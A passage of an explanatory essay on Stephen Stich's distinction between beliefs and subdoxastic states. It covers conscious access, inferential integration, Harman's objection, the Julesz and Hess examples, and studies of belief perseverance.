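# Beliefs and subdoxastic states: Stich's distinction, Fodor's modules, and whether belief must be central

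## What are subdoxastic states?

A subdoxastic state is a state of mind that carries information and helps to cause a person's beliefs without itself being a belief. Stephen Stich (1978) named these states in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, combining a prefix meaning "below" with *doxa*, the Greek word for opinion. For example, a driver sees, and so believes, that the lorry ahead is nearer than the bridge. Her visual system has compared the slightly different images in her two eyes. This comparison helps to produce her belief, but she has no opinion about it and may never have heard that such comparisons take place.

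Stich's definition covers psychological states that play a role in "the proximate causal history of beliefs" and are not beliefs. It excludes the light coming off the lorry, which is not a psychological state. It also excludes the driver's lessons of ten years ago, which are too remote to be proximate causes. Stich calls the remaining states heterogeneous. The definition is largely negative, so it is only as clear as the notion of belief it relies on.

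### Belief, representation and inference

Philosophers use "belief" for any state of taking something to be true, however ordinary, that a person stores and can use in reasoning and action. Someone who believes that the shop shuts at six can use that belief to decide when to leave home, to answer a neighbour who asks, and to conclude at seven that it is too late to buy milk there.

At any given moment, we aren't thinking about most of our beliefs. A woman busy with her tax return still believes that her mother's maiden name was Price, although she hasn't thought of it for months. This is a standing belief, and it becomes occurrent when somebody asks her for the name and she recalls it. Stich also uses a maiden name to show that a question can bring to consciousness a belief that a person has had all along.

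Beliefs also represent things. The belief that the keys are in the coat is about the keys, and it is false if they are on the table. Psychologists use the word "represent" more widely, for inner states that carry information about something, whether or not anyone would call them beliefs. Stich only hints at how to understand this usage. He suggests that to say a state represents that *p* is to say that it resembles the belief that *p* in some interesting way, perhaps in its usual causes, the inferences it enters into, or its other effects. He sets no minimum degree of resemblance; how much is enough depends on what the investigator wants to explain. So a psychologist can say that a state of the visual system represents a tiny displacement between two dots without saying that the viewer believes anything about it.

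Inference here means a psychological process, not a logical relation between sentences. When a man sees a wet street and infers that it has rained, his belief that the street is wet causes his belief that it has rained, because of what the two beliefs are about. A knock on the head might also cause a belief, but that wouldn't be an inference. The process follows logic only loosely. People never draw most of the conclusions that their beliefs would support, and some of the conclusions they do draw don't follow.

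### Where inference stops

If the man says he believes it has rained because the street is wet, we can ask why he believes the street is wet. His answers must eventually stop, or they would go in a circle or continue forever. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, therefore hold that some beliefs are non-inferential, meaning that they serve as premises for other beliefs but are not themselves inferred from any.

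Philosophers have long disputed which beliefs are non-inferential. The orthodox view since Descartes admits only beliefs about one's own mind, such as the belief that one seems to see something wet. Some later philosophers also include most ordinary perceptual beliefs, such as Stich's example of believing that there is a pig nearby when a pig has just come into view a few metres away. Stich does not need to settle the dispute, because both sides accept that there are non-inferential beliefs of some kind, and these beliefs have causes too. A person who sees the pig does not infer that it is there from other things she believes, but much happens between the light striking her eyes and her forming the belief. The distinction is between her beliefs, inferred or not, and the states that produce the non-inferential ones. Epistemologists typically said nothing about those states, and Stich supposes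 that they sensibly considered them a matter for psychologists.

### Judging a sentence grammatical

Suppose an experimenter uses examples to teach the words "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" to someone who has never studied grammar, then reads her a new sentence, such as "The dog that bit me it ran off". She rejects it at once. She believes that the sentence is ungrammatical, but if the experimenter asks how she came to think so, she can say only that it sounds wrong. Speakers sort new sentences this way very consistently, and their skill seems to owe little to grammar lessons.

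On Stich's account, her verdict probably depends on a system of states that stores information about the grammar of English. Philosophers and linguists call this tacit knowledge, meaning information that guides a person's competence although the person cannot state it. Noam Chomsky, the linguist who made the idea famous, later preferred the verb "cognize". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* contrasts two things that an English speaker called Ruth may know. She knows that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois and will say so if asked, but she can neither think about the grammar of English nor explain it to anyone. This is unsurprising, since linguists formulate its rules in technical concepts that the average speaker lacks.

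A speaker may not store grammatical rules at all. The rules may only describe her speech from outside, as equations can describe the movements of a cyclist rounding a corner who doesn't know them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine that illustrates the difference. Boys in one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar, and boys in another learn it from a streamlined one that allows exactly the same sentences. The boys end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each grammar guides only half of them. An observer who had only their sentences could not tell which grammar a boy had learned.

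Stich's example requires only that some states store grammatical information and that the speaker's judgment depends on them. He calls the idea that speakers store a grammar a plausible speculation, and he suspects that the information does not take the form of rules. He also dismisses as "wildly implausible" the simplest model of how stored rules might work, in which the mind tries to derive a sentence from its rules and approves the sentence if the derivation succeeds.

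### Seeing depth in random dots

People judge distance from many cues, including perspective, surface texture, shading and the way near things cover far ones. Another cue is binocular disparity, the small difference between what the two eyes receive. Bela Julesz, whose experiments Stich takes from his 1970 book *The Cyclopean Eye*, found a way to remove every cue except disparity. He filled a 100-by-100 grid with random black and white dots and gave each eye its own copy. When the copies were identical, viewers saw no depth. When he moved a patch of dots in one copy toward the nose, they saw the patch in front of the rest, and when he moved it toward the ear, they saw it behind.

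Because the dots are random, depth information comes only from comparing the two pictures. So something in the viewer has to work out which dot on the left corresponds to which on the right, and then measure how far apart they lie. Stich imagines a state representing that a dot on a certain part of the left retina lies five arcseconds further toward the nose than its partner on the right retina (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The viewer knows nothing of this. She believes that some of the dots look nearer than others, but she can't say why she believes it.

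This example is stronger than the example of grammar. One can doubt that speakers store a grammar, but it is very hard to see how anyone could see depth in Julesz's dots without registering disparity in some form. Stich writes that states representing features of the retinal images seem "inevitable" here.

### Preferring a photograph

The last example comes from the psychologist Eckhard Hess. As Stich tells it, Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly reported that she looked more attractive in the retouched picture. They could not say why, and generally could not point to any difference between the pictures. Stich supposes that some state in each man recorded the difference in pupil size and helped to produce the belief that one picture was more attractive.

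Stich admits that the pupil case is his least clear. No amount of prompting will make a viewer aware of retinal disparity, but some of Hess's men might well have noticed the pupils if somebody had asked about them. That makes the case look rather like the maiden name example, where a question brings an existing belief to mind. Stich replies that the men would instead form a new belief when asked, and that the earlier state would perhaps play a part in forming it. His reason is inferential integration, which he uses along with conscious access to distinguish beliefs from other states.

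Later papers cast doubt on Hess's finding and disagree about what he found. Cossu, Trupia and Estes (2024), in *Beauty is in the iris*, report that his 1965 article included no measure of attractiveness, and that his 1975 article described an unpublished study without giving the number of participants or any statistics. The article *Emotional expressions beyond facial muscle actions* says instead that, in the 1965 work, men unaware of the retouching liked the woman with large pupils better and called her "prettier" and "softer". (Both accounts could be true if the men volunteered these words without being asked for a rating.) Hess's wider research on pupils also used small samples. De Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess*, reran five of his other experiments. They confirmed that pupils widen with mental effort and at arousing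 material, but not that men's and women's pupils respond differently or that viewers' pupils mimic the ones they see. They did not retest the preference for enlarged pupils.

Other researchers did, and their results conflict. In *동자 크기가 매력지각에 미치는 효과에 있어서 남여차이*, a Korean study of sex differences in the effect, Kim (2009) found that people preferred enlarged pupils, but only women did so consistently, which fits poorly with a claim about men. In *How Does Pupillary Response Contribute to Interpersonal Preference Evaluation?*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2017) used line drawings and found that faces with smaller pupils looked more attractive. Cossu and colleagues list thirteen earlier publications with conflicting results. Five found no effect, though none of those five had more than 33 participants.

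Their own six preregistered experiments favour small pupils. In one, 252 people chose between two photographs of the same person and picked the one with constricted pupils 60 per cent of the time. In another, 257 students rated pictures of eyes from 0 to 100 and gave those with constricted pupils an average of 51.8 and those with dilated pupils 48.0. In a third, the researchers found no significant difference in their first sample of about 600 people and found one only after adding a second sample of the same size, which makes a false positive somewhat more likely. Their explanation is that a small pupil exposes more of the iris and so makes the eye look brighter.

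Lau, Sauter and Huckauf (2022), in *Small Pupils Lead to Lower Judgements of a Person's Characteristics*, found that people gave eyes with unnaturally tiny pupils low ratings on attractiveness and other measures, but the effects were weak when pupil sizes were realistic. If there is a general preference, it is slight, and the larger recent experiments suggest that it is the opposite of the one Hess reported.

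Stich's example would still work if people preferred small pupils, because it requires only that pupil size influence their judgment without their being aware of it. There is some evidence that they are unaware. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes experiments in which Clara Colombatto and Brian Scholl varied the size of the pupils in pictures of faces. Participants again found faces with big pupils less attractive, but only two of the 60 mentioned any difference in the eyes afterwards, and one of those two thought the difference was in colour. Still, the effect is small and contested, so the dots are a much better example to base the distinction on.

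### Why the boundary was in doubt

By the 1970s many cognitive psychologists thought of the mind as an information processor, and they described seeing in the same terms as thinking. On this view, the visual system takes in data and computes conclusions from it, much as a person does when working out a puzzle. If both seeing and thinking are inference, the distinction between a belief and the states that underlie it may seem to be a holdover from everyday talk. Stich complained that much of the best psychology of the day ignored the distinction without explanation.

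Gilbert Harman had come close to giving a reason in his book *Thought* (1973). A perceiver uses overlapping surfaces and gradients of texture to judge how far away things are, and it is natural to call this inference. But how things look to her already depends on such inferences, so they must start at an earlier stage, which Harman took to be the stimulation of the senses. He added the common assumption that only beliefs can serve as premises. It follows that stimulations of the retina are beliefs, and that no state in the process leading from them to the perceiver's opinions is subdoxastic.

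Stich accepted much of this. He thought it likely that inference reaches far down into perception, although he held that experiments should settle the question, not what it is natural to say. He gave up the assumption that only beliefs take part in inference. But he did not accept that the dispute was merely about a word. If the states people ordinarily call beliefs differ psychologically from the rest, then stretching "belief" to cover them all just means that someone will have to invent a new word for the old class.

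In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor explained the difference between beliefs and subdoxastic states by the mind's structure. Perception and language, he argued, depend on modules, special-purpose systems that each use a restricted store of information. Beliefs, on his view, form in central systems, which can draw on anything the person knows.

That raises the question of whether belief must be central, or whether a state with narrower connections, perhaps one used only within its module, could also be a belief. If such states are not beliefs, we can still ask how far they guide, as beliefs do, what a person, an animal or a language model concludes and does.

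## How does Stich separate beliefs from subdoxastic states?

Up to page 511 of his 1978 paper, Stich works out what people go by when they call some states beliefs and not others. In the remaining pages, he argues that psychologists ought to care about this distinction. That needs a separate argument, because people can consistently sort things by features that don't matter to any science. Gardeners mostly agree about which plants are weeds, for example, but botanists have little use for the category. Stich allows on page 500 that belief might turn out to be like that, but he complains that psychologists had dropped the distinction without finding out what it was based on.

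In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, a chapter of his 1983 book, Stich describes two kinds of inquiry into belief. We can ask how our ordinary concept of belief works, or we can ask what sort of thing a belief is, as a scientist would, using evidence from any source. The second inquiry still needs the first, since an investigator who ignores how people use the word "belief" may end up describing something else.

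### Access to one's own beliefs

Suppose a woman believes that the chemist's on the corner has closed. If somebody asks her whether it has closed, she will say yes, and she will also say yes if asked whether she believes it has. Stich counts these as two abilities (p. 504), because toddlers have the first without the second. A small child will agree that the dog is outside but may be stumped by "Do you believe that?" In normal adults the two abilities go together, and Stich finds it hard to think they are unconnected.

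Both abilities go with a third, awareness. The question will usually bring the closed shop to mind even if the woman is paralysed and can't answer, or wants to mislead and answers falsely. Stich finds no standard English name for this experience, which some philosophers call having the occurrent belief. It often includes a felt inclination to answer, or a silent answer in thought. He doesn't try to describe it further, and he doesn't much mind whether it is one kind of experience or several.

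Skidelsky (2007), in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, objects in a note that Stich mixes two notions of consciousness here. Information is conscious in the access sense if the person can report it and reason with it, and in the phenomenal sense if having it in mind feels like something. Philosophers dispute whether beliefs feel like anything, so she recommends keeping to the access sense. Stich could accept this with little change to his view, because people's inability to report their stored grammar or retinal disparity is enough to show that neither is access conscious.

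Roughly, if a normal adult believes that *p* and somebody asks her whether *p*, she will generally say that *p*, provided she is paying attention, understands the language, is inclined to cooperate and has no motive to deceive. Because this generalisation concerns what would happen if someone asked, a person can have access to a belief that nobody ever asks her about.

Freud's followers raise an apparent exception, because they attribute to people beliefs that those people sincerely deny. A psychoanalyst might hold that a man believes his father despised him, although the man says in good faith that the idea never crossed his mind. Stich has "some qualms" about how seriously to take psychoanalysis, but he doesn't need to reject it. He reads it as proposing a mechanism that interferes with the ordinary process leading from belief to assent or awareness, so he limits the generalisation to cases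 where no such mechanism is at work (p. 505). The man's state can then count as a belief, because he would assent to it if the mechanism weren't interfering.

Stored grammar and retinal disparity do badly on this test. Speakers don't assent to a statement of a rule of their grammar the way they assent to what they believe, and they aren't aware of the rules. Stich remarks that if they were, writing a grammar would be far less work. People who view the random dots are aware of which dots look nearer, but not of the retinal disparity.

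Stich himself raises a problem with the clause about blocking. Some unsuspected mechanism might be blocking our access to the states about disparity too, in which case they would have the same status as the man's belief about his father. He says that we might be willing to call such a state a belief if we had evidence of an active block, but that we would be much more reluctant to accept a whole category of beliefs that are by nature closed to awareness.

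The philosopher Martin Davies later turned the possibility into an objection, which Skidelsky reconstructs. If blocked states can be beliefs, the most typical subdoxastic states may count as blocked beliefs. Excluding them would require restricting what counts as blocking, and the restriction would probably amount to a new criterion unrelated to access. Skidelsky agrees with that much but adds that a defender of the access criterion could refuse to admit unconscious beliefs in the first place. She points out that well-established theories of language and vision refer to unconscious processing states, but she doubts that any well-established theory refers to unconscious *beliefs*.

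In practice, the objection is less damaging than it looks. An analyst who says that something is blocking a belief should be able to point to some evidence, such as the patient assenting once the obstacle is gone. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that we would report disparities if an obstacle were removed. Davies still has a point in principle, because Stich says that some states are closed "by nature" and the access criterion doesn't explain what this nature is.

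### Inferential integration

Stich's second criterion is that beliefs generate further beliefs by inference (p. 506). He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that with suitable additional beliefs almost any belief can help to yield almost any other. For example, a man may infer from the closure of the chemist's that his aunt won't visit on Sunday, though the two seem unrelated, if he believes that she only ever visits when she has a prescription to collect there. More generally, someone who believes that *p*, and comes to believe that if *p* then *q*, may well come to believe that *q*, whatever *p* and *q* are about. Inductive inference can connect beliefs in many other ways.

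Stich is pointing to how easily any two beliefs can be connected by putting an "if" between them. Even this simplest connection doesn't work for a subdoxastic state.

*Beliefs as Mental Sentences* contains a helpful account of why the recipe is so general. In everyday psychology, Stich says there, beliefs often interact because of the logical form of what a person believes. Maggie believes that all Italians love pasta. When she comes to believe that everyone at Sven's party is Italian, she will probably conclude that everyone at the party loves pasta, and she would make the same move about Danes and herring. Stich imagines that a person's beliefs are sentences on a small screen in her head, and that a device scans the screen and adds new sentences according to what it finds. If someone covers up one of the premises, the conclusion no longer appears. By the same reasoning, a sentence stored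 anywhere else in the head would never combine with the ones on the screen, however true or useful it was. (Stich uses the screen to explain the theory that beliefs are sentences in the brain. His 1978 argument doesn't depend on that theory.)

Stich qualifies his claim about integration on page 507. People leave many inferences undrawn, and there is no reason to assume in advance that they could draw every inference that logic permits. There may even be beliefs that nobody could acquire by inference. So his claim is about potential inferential links between beliefs, and a person may never use most of them.

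Isolation is also a matter of degree. Subdoxastic states help produce beliefs, and Stich grants, at least for the sake of argument, that some of the processes involved are inferences. But each subdoxastic state can lead to only a narrow range of beliefs, and only a narrow range of beliefs can lead to it. He pictures beliefs as forming one consciously accessible subsystem, with subdoxastic states scattered among several special-purpose ones. There may be many inferences among the states within a special-purpose subsystem, but those states have very limited contact with beliefs, and probably even less, or none, with the states of other special-purpose subsystems.

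### The stored rule and the belief about Chomsky

Stich's best test of this is on pages 508 and 509. Let *r* be a rule of English grammar, and suppose that a speaker, Dora, has a language system that stores *r* and uses it whenever she listens to anyone. Dora also comes to believe that if *r*, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Although her mind now contains both the rule and the conditional, she doesn't conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken, and nothing in her situation would lead her to.

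By contrast, a linguist who *believes* that *r* and holds the same conditional belief is likely to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. He will do so even if he is wrong about *r* and no speaker of English stores it, because the inference starts from his belief and not from the workings of his language system.

The difficulty of the rule doesn't explain Dora's failure. She understands *r* well enough to have a belief about what follows from it, so she has the concepts that the inference requires. Stich acknowledges in a footnote that he is assuming a grammatical rule can be stated in a way that makes sense as the content of a belief. He also assumes that speakers store rules, which he suspects is false. The second assumption matters less, since the test could be run on any stored information about grammar that a sentence can express.

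People constantly miss obvious conclusions, as Stich allows, but a reminder or a few minutes' thought usually puts that right. Dora's case is different, because reminding her of the conditional would not help. She would have to learn from a textbook or her friend that *r* is a rule of English, and she would then have a belief with the same content as the state she has had since childhood.

In Stich's second case, a linguist believes that no transformational rule has a certain characteristic. (In the grammars of the period, a transformational rule converted one sentence structure into another, such as a statement into the matching question.) If he comes to believe that some transformational rule does have the characteristic, he may well give up the generalisation. But if such a rule is merely stored in his language system, he can go on defending the generalisation, even in sentences he uses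 that rule to produce.

Some knowledge of language can still be used in reasoning. Someone who knows what "widow" means can use that knowledge to work out whether a neighbour was once married. Waights Hickman argues that speakers have rationally accessible knowledge of facts and principles about meaning, and that their competence consists partly in this knowledge. If Waights Hickman is right, much of what we know about meaning would pass the test that *r* fails, and Stich's conclusion would hold for rules of grammar but not for language as a whole.

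The contrast is even sharper for the random dots. Let *d* be the proposition that a dot on a certain part of the left retina lies five arcseconds further toward the nose than its partner on the right. The visual state that represents *d* can lead directly to beliefs about which dots look nearer, and perhaps to a few others about the visual field. The *belief* that *d* could lead to almost any other belief. A person might acquire that belief in many ways, for example by trusting an experimenter who tells her so, but most likely no belief can lead by inference to the visual state (p. 510). Her stereoscopic vision therefore stays the same when she is told about the displacement.

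### Why the pupil case needs the second criterion

The criteria agree in the first two examples but might conflict in Hess's experiment, because some of the men might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. The state that recorded pupil size might then be a belief that these men had all along, if access were the only criterion.

Stich holds that the man forms a new belief when asked, and on page 511 he gives a reason to think the earlier state was not a belief. Suppose the man also believes that the girl's earlobes are much enlarged in the retouched photograph. If he believed that her pupils were enlarged too, he might conclude that several of her facial features were enlarged. With only the subdoxastic state, he is unlikely to draw that conclusion unless the state first gives rise to a conscious belief about the pupils. Until then, the information about her pupils can affect how attractive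 he finds her, but he can't combine it with his belief about her earlobes.

An example from Harman shows why Stich couldn't have rested his case on the man's thought being new when he is asked. Almost everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, but few people have an explicit mental representation of that sum. They believe it implicitly, since it clearly follows from other things they believe. If asked, they may well form the explicit thought for the first time, but we don't usually take this to mean that they had no opinion before. One could likewise say that Hess's men implicitly believed that the pupils were larger, but the earlobe example suggests a difference. A person can use her grasp of arithmetic to count anything, while the record of the pupils, as far as Stich supposes, has only one use.

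### Harman's argument from perception

In *Thought*, Harman (1973) defined mental states by their role in a functional system. On that approach, it is reasonable to call a state a belief if it functions as a premise, however little it resembles an ordinary opinion.

Harman begins his argument that retinal stimulations are beliefs by claiming that it is natural to say a perceiver infers where things are. In the passages Stich quotes, Harman anticipates the objection that this is a special sense of "infer". He replies that we naturally describe computers as calculating and inferring, and that psychologists now think of perceivers as information processors too.

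Descartes could have accepted this if the premises were beliefs about how things look. Harman thinks the premises are earlier than that, in the stimulation of the senses, because inference has already shaped how things look. He sees some reason to count these stimulations among the perceiver's beliefs, since the perceiver uses them much as he uses his beliefs when he reasons.

Stich divides the argument into two stages (p. 513). The first is meant to establish that inference extends down to the retina, and the second adds the principle that inference relates only beliefs.

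Stich largely accepts the first stage, but not because it is the natural thing to say. We need to know whether the process that leads from stimulation to belief is fundamentally similar to the one that leads from old beliefs to new ones. In 1978 nobody understood either process well enough to be sure, but Stich thought that recent models made it plausible that the two were "essentially congruent" (p. 514). He returned to the subject in a paper he gave a few years later, *Beyond Inference in Perception* (Stich, 1983). Followers of the psychologist J. J. Gibson held that the stimulus is so rich in information that the perceptual system can just pick it up, without complex inference. Stich answers that talk of picking up information doesn't tell us what happens between the stimulus and the percept.

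One might try to block the first stage of Harman's argument by requiring more of inference. According to an idea found in the logician Gottlob Frege, a person who makes an inference must in some way represent her premise as supporting her conclusion. Nobody represents a retinal displacement as supporting anything, at least not in a way she could become aware of. The opening chapter of *Reasoning as a Mental Process* argues against this idea, on the grounds that many mental transitions have the hallmarks of inference even though the person isn't aware of what she is responding to or why. If that is right, Stich was wise not to rely on this requirement.

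Stich gives up the principle in the second stage and keeps our ordinary judgment about which states are beliefs, while Harman does the opposite.

Hypothetical reasoning provides a good reason to side with Stich, though he doesn't mention it. *Literal Perceptual Inference*, a later defence of an account of inference based on Harman's, points out that a person reasoning hypothetically may infer Q from P while believing neither. A detective can suppose that the butler had the key and infer that he could have got into the study, without believing either. The paper therefore replaces belief with a weaker attitude of acceptance. So the principle that only beliefs take part in inference fails for ordinary reasoning, even if we set perception aside. Harman could amend it to cover suppositions as well. But if some premises aren't beliefs, we can't conclude that a state is a belief just because it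 serves as a premise.

Harman's own theory of inference creates a further difficulty for him. In a passage that *Literal Perceptual Inference* quotes, he says that our premises are all our prior beliefs and our conclusion is the total view that results. He thinks we adjust the whole to make it a more coherent explanation, while changing as little as we can. If retinal stimulations were beliefs, they should be part of this adjustment, along with our views on Chomsky and the chemist's. But Stich's disparity state seems to contribute to judgments of depth and hardly anything else. *Literal Perceptual Inference* notes that Harman's account, taken strictly, leaves no room for inference inside a sealed-off system, and argues that perception isn't sealed off. That may be true, but it is a claim about how the brain works, and Harman can't derive it from the meaning of "inference".

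### Is the dispute only about a word?

Stich admits on page 514 that his account makes his disagreement with Harman sound "largely terminological". They describe the same chain of events, but Harman calls more states "beliefs" and Stich calls more relations "inference".

We can test this by adopting Harman's usage, on which Dora believes that *r*. She also believes that if *r* then Chomsky is mistaken. A psychologist who says that people with two such beliefs tend to draw the conclusion will now be wrong about Dora and every other speaker in her position. To correct the prediction, he has to restrict it to beliefs like the linguist's, which people can report and combine with whatever else they think. He will soon want a short name for such beliefs, which is the new word that Stich predicts on page 515. Whether to call both states beliefs is a verbal question, but psychologists will have to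 describe the difference between Dora and the linguist either way.

This works only if the difference is real and fairly general. Stich argues from three examples, all involving processes he says are poorly understood, and reports no experiment designed to test it. At the end he calls the distinction important "at least prima facie". Since isolation is a matter of degree, some states could also fall between the two categories.

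*Literal Perceptual Inference* suggests that the difference may be shallower than Stich thought. Some beliefs have much narrower inferential roles than others. Early visual states always concern particular things here and now, located in relation to the perceiver, so we should expect their roles to be narrow simply because of what they are about. On this view, we don't need to suppose that they are a different kind of state from beliefs.

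Stich's choice of comparisons partly answers this objection. He compares the state that represents *d* with the belief that *d*, rather than with a belief about, say, the economy. The belief that *d* is as promiscuous as any other belief, and since both states are about the same dot, their subject matter can't explain why the belief is more promiscuous.

The paper also questions whether early visual states are normally inaccessible. We are often aware of edges and shapes, which early vision represents, though not of the assumptions that guide it, such as that light comes from above. Stich would probably have to concede some of this. But his example was disparity, and counting some representations of edges as accessible wouldn't make those of disparity accessible. The paper's claim is about inference, so it doesn't depend on whether the assumption about light is a belief or a subdoxastic state,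 a question Stich wanted to keep separate from the one about inference.

### What a subdoxastic state represents

If retinal stimulations are beliefs, we should be able to say what the perceiver believes. Harman recognizes that the typical perceiver knows nothing about his retina, so the belief can't be that it is being stimulated in a certain way. His solution is that the data are the stimulations themselves, not information about them, and that these stimulations are non-linguistic representations we can't easily put into words. We would need to know much more about the perceptual system to express them, and even then it might be impossible.

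Stich calls part of this a bluff (p. 516). More knowledge of the system wouldn't help, because whatever *p* we proposed, the perceiver couldn't report it and could hardly use it in reasoning, so we would again refuse to say that he believes it. Stich thinks Harman has in effect conceded the distinction, since the states with supposedly inexpressible contents are the very ones Stich calls subdoxastic.

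Stich gives his own diagnosis on page 510. If a state that represents *p* is a belief at all, it must be the belief that *p*. The visual state of the woman viewing the random dots represents that one dot lies five arcseconds further toward the nose than another (*d*), but she plainly doesn't believe that *d*. So if we insist that the state is a belief, we can't say which belief it is. There is no mystery if we accept that the state represents *d* without being a belief.

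On Stich's resemblance account, the viewer's visual state represents that *d* because it resembles the belief that *d*, which serves as the prototype, in some way that interests us. A vision scientist who has measured the displacement believes that *d*. If he knows how the two eyes work together, he can infer that the dot will look nearer than its surroundings, and the viewer's visual state leads her to the same belief. His belief and her visual state therefore share part of their inferential role. They differ in the rest of that role and in how they come about, but the shared part may be enough for someone explaining depth perception.

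The account lets two states have the same content and very different roles, which Stich needs for his comparisons, but it is rather permissive. The visual state leads to the belief that the patch looks nearer, and many other beliefs might lead to that same belief, including ones that describe the two images in quite different terms. Stich replies that which of these beliefs the state resembles depends on the needs of the investigation. That is a reasonable way to choose a label for the state, but it weakens his answer to the objection about subject matter, because the state and the belief are now "about the same thing" only loosely.

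*Literal Perceptual Inference* raises a related point. Someone who says that there is an edge 20 degrees from vertical in the upper-left quadrant of her visual field is in a different state from someone who lacks the concepts of a quadrant and of the vertical. But this might only mean that she has more complex beliefs than a dog has, and a dog's beliefs are also hard to specify. So difficulty finding the right sentence to describe a state is weak evidence that the state isn't a belief. Stich's case would be safer if it rested on what Dora and the viewers fail to conclude, and he says that nothing in his paper depends on his theory of content.

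### The question Stich leaves open

On his last page, Stich guesses that psychologists had overlooked the distinction because, like Harman, they were so taken with inferential models of perception and thought that they didn't notice how few inferences connect beliefs with subdoxastic states. He also suggests that many kept behaviourism's distaste for talk of conscious awareness after they had given up behaviourism itself.

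He then asks why access and integration "run in tandem". Neither is defined in terms of the other, so we can imagine a state that a person could report whenever asked but that never affected her reasoning, or one that fed into all her reasoning but that she could never report. Of his examples, the pupil state comes closest to separating the two, but even there he thinks that the man reports a new belief and not the state itself. Stich's hunch is that some underlying mechanism accounts for both features. He doesn't propose one, and he says he isn't aware of any premises from which he inferred the hunch.

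By 1983 Stich had begun to doubt that beliefs exist. As Horgan and Woodward summarise his argument, work at the time suggested that a mature cognitive psychology would posit nothing identifiable as a belief, and if so, people don't have beliefs. He was more cautious a decade later, when Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, concluded that the argument that beliefs don't exist fails on some readings of "folk psychology", the everyday theory of mind that is claimed to be false.

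## Does it matter to a belief how it was caused?

Someone can come to believe that a dot is displaced on a person's retina by taking an experimenter's word for it or by working it out from the readings of an instrument, and Stich (1978, p. 509) adds that almost any other belief could lead to it too. For example, a woman who believes that the milk has gone off, and for some reason also believes that if the milk has gone off then the dot is displaced, may conclude that the dot is displaced. By contrast, the visual state with the same content ordinarily comes only from the eyes.

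This looks like a third mark of belief, which we might call indifference to causal origin. Stich names only two, conscious access and inferential integration, and the dot is one of his examples of integration. Turning that example into a general criterion goes further than he did.

The phrase may mean only that a person can acquire a belief from almost any source. It may also mean that a belief, once held, plays the same role wherever it came from, or that a belief's causal history has nothing to do with whether it is a belief. The example supports the first claim. It doesn't show that the belief plays the same role in someone who read it off an instrument and someone who heard it from a friend, although Stich seems to take this for granted. Nor does it show that history is irrelevant to whether something is a belief. History could matter even if beliefs can come from almost any source, just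 as a banknote can reach your pocket by any number of routes but is a forgery if it didn't start out at the proper printing works.

### How open are beliefs to different sources?

Psychologists have produced beliefs by giving people false information. In one procedure, they tell participants that something happened to them in childhood when it didn't. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, reports that this feedback consistently raises average belief in the event, but that only 18 to 53 per cent of participants clearly respond to it.

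The claim that a belief can come from "almost any source" means only that we can't rule out testimony, instruments or deduction in advance, as we can for the state that registers disparity. A source may still fail to produce a belief. Whether testimony succeeds, for example, depends on what else the hearer thinks, including whether she trusts the speaker.

Even that may have exceptions. If a person can come to believe that they seem to see something wet only by seeming to see it, that belief has a single source, but we would still call it a belief.

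### Opinions that outlast their evidence

If a belief has the same effects whatever caused it, it might keep having them after its source has been discredited. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested this in two experiments, one with 60 female high school students and one with 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, a task new to them. The experimenters told them they had done well or badly, regardless of their performance, and later explained thoroughly that these results had been assigned at random. Those told they had done well still tended to think themselves better at the task than those told they had done badly. In the second experiment, observers watched both the scoring and the explanation, and the false results still affected their opinions of the participants.

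Ross and colleagues report that the mistaken self-assessments generally disappeared when the experimenters also discussed how such impressions can persist.

*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* provides a more recent count, though from a different design. Of 366 people who received misinformation, 312 moved their opinion in its direction by at least 0.2 on the researchers' scale. After a retraction, 251 were still at least 0.2 beyond where they had started, about four in five of those who had moved. This count is generous because it includes people who gave up most of the change.

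Other studies find much less perseverance. In *Unringing the bell*, 52 per cent of participants believed in an invented event from their past before the researchers debriefed them, and 6.8 per cent believed in it immediately afterwards. Three days later the figure was 8 per cent of those who replied.

The difference may lie in what people learn from a debriefing. A student who discovers that her score was random loses a reason to think she is good at the task, but she doesn't gain a reason to think she is bad at it. Someone who discovers that researchers made up an event gains a good reason to think it never happened. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) report results that fit this explanation. They showed people a video of a theft and then slipped false details into questions about it, such as a woman's red jacket when the jacket was grey. A week after an ordinary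 debriefing, some participants still endorsed the false details. In a second study, with 439 participants, the effect of the misinformation disappeared when the researchers told people exactly which details were false during the debriefing.

Perseverance therefore gives only partial support to the idea that a belief works independently of its source. The students' opinions survived the loss of the original evidence, but by then they may have had other support. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two fictitious case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, and asked some of the participants to write down why this might be so. Participants kept their theories after learning that the cases were invented, and the results suggested that this was partly because they had thought up explanations.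 A student who hears that she is good at spotting fake notes may likewise remember occasions when she saw through somebody, and she still has those memories after the score is discredited.

These findings make it harder to define belief by its response to evidence. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* attributes such a criterion to the philosopher Tamar Gendler. If the criterion required an opinion to disappear along with the evidence that first produced it, the students would have no beliefs about their own ability, even though they would tell you what they thought of it.

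### Forgotten reasons and remembered sources

Harman discusses these experiments in his 1986 book *Change in View*. He imagines a student, Karen, whose aptitude test shows a talent for science and music but not for history or philosophy. She had done well in history and badly in music, so she concludes that the history course was easy and that she hadn't worked hard enough at music. She then learns that the test results were not hers. On one theory of rational belief, she should drop every opinion based on them. Harman objects that people rarely keep track of their reasons, so this theory would require us to give up most of what we believe. He thinks it reasonable to keep a belief unless one has a positive reason to doubt it, such as the belief that one's reasons for it were bad.

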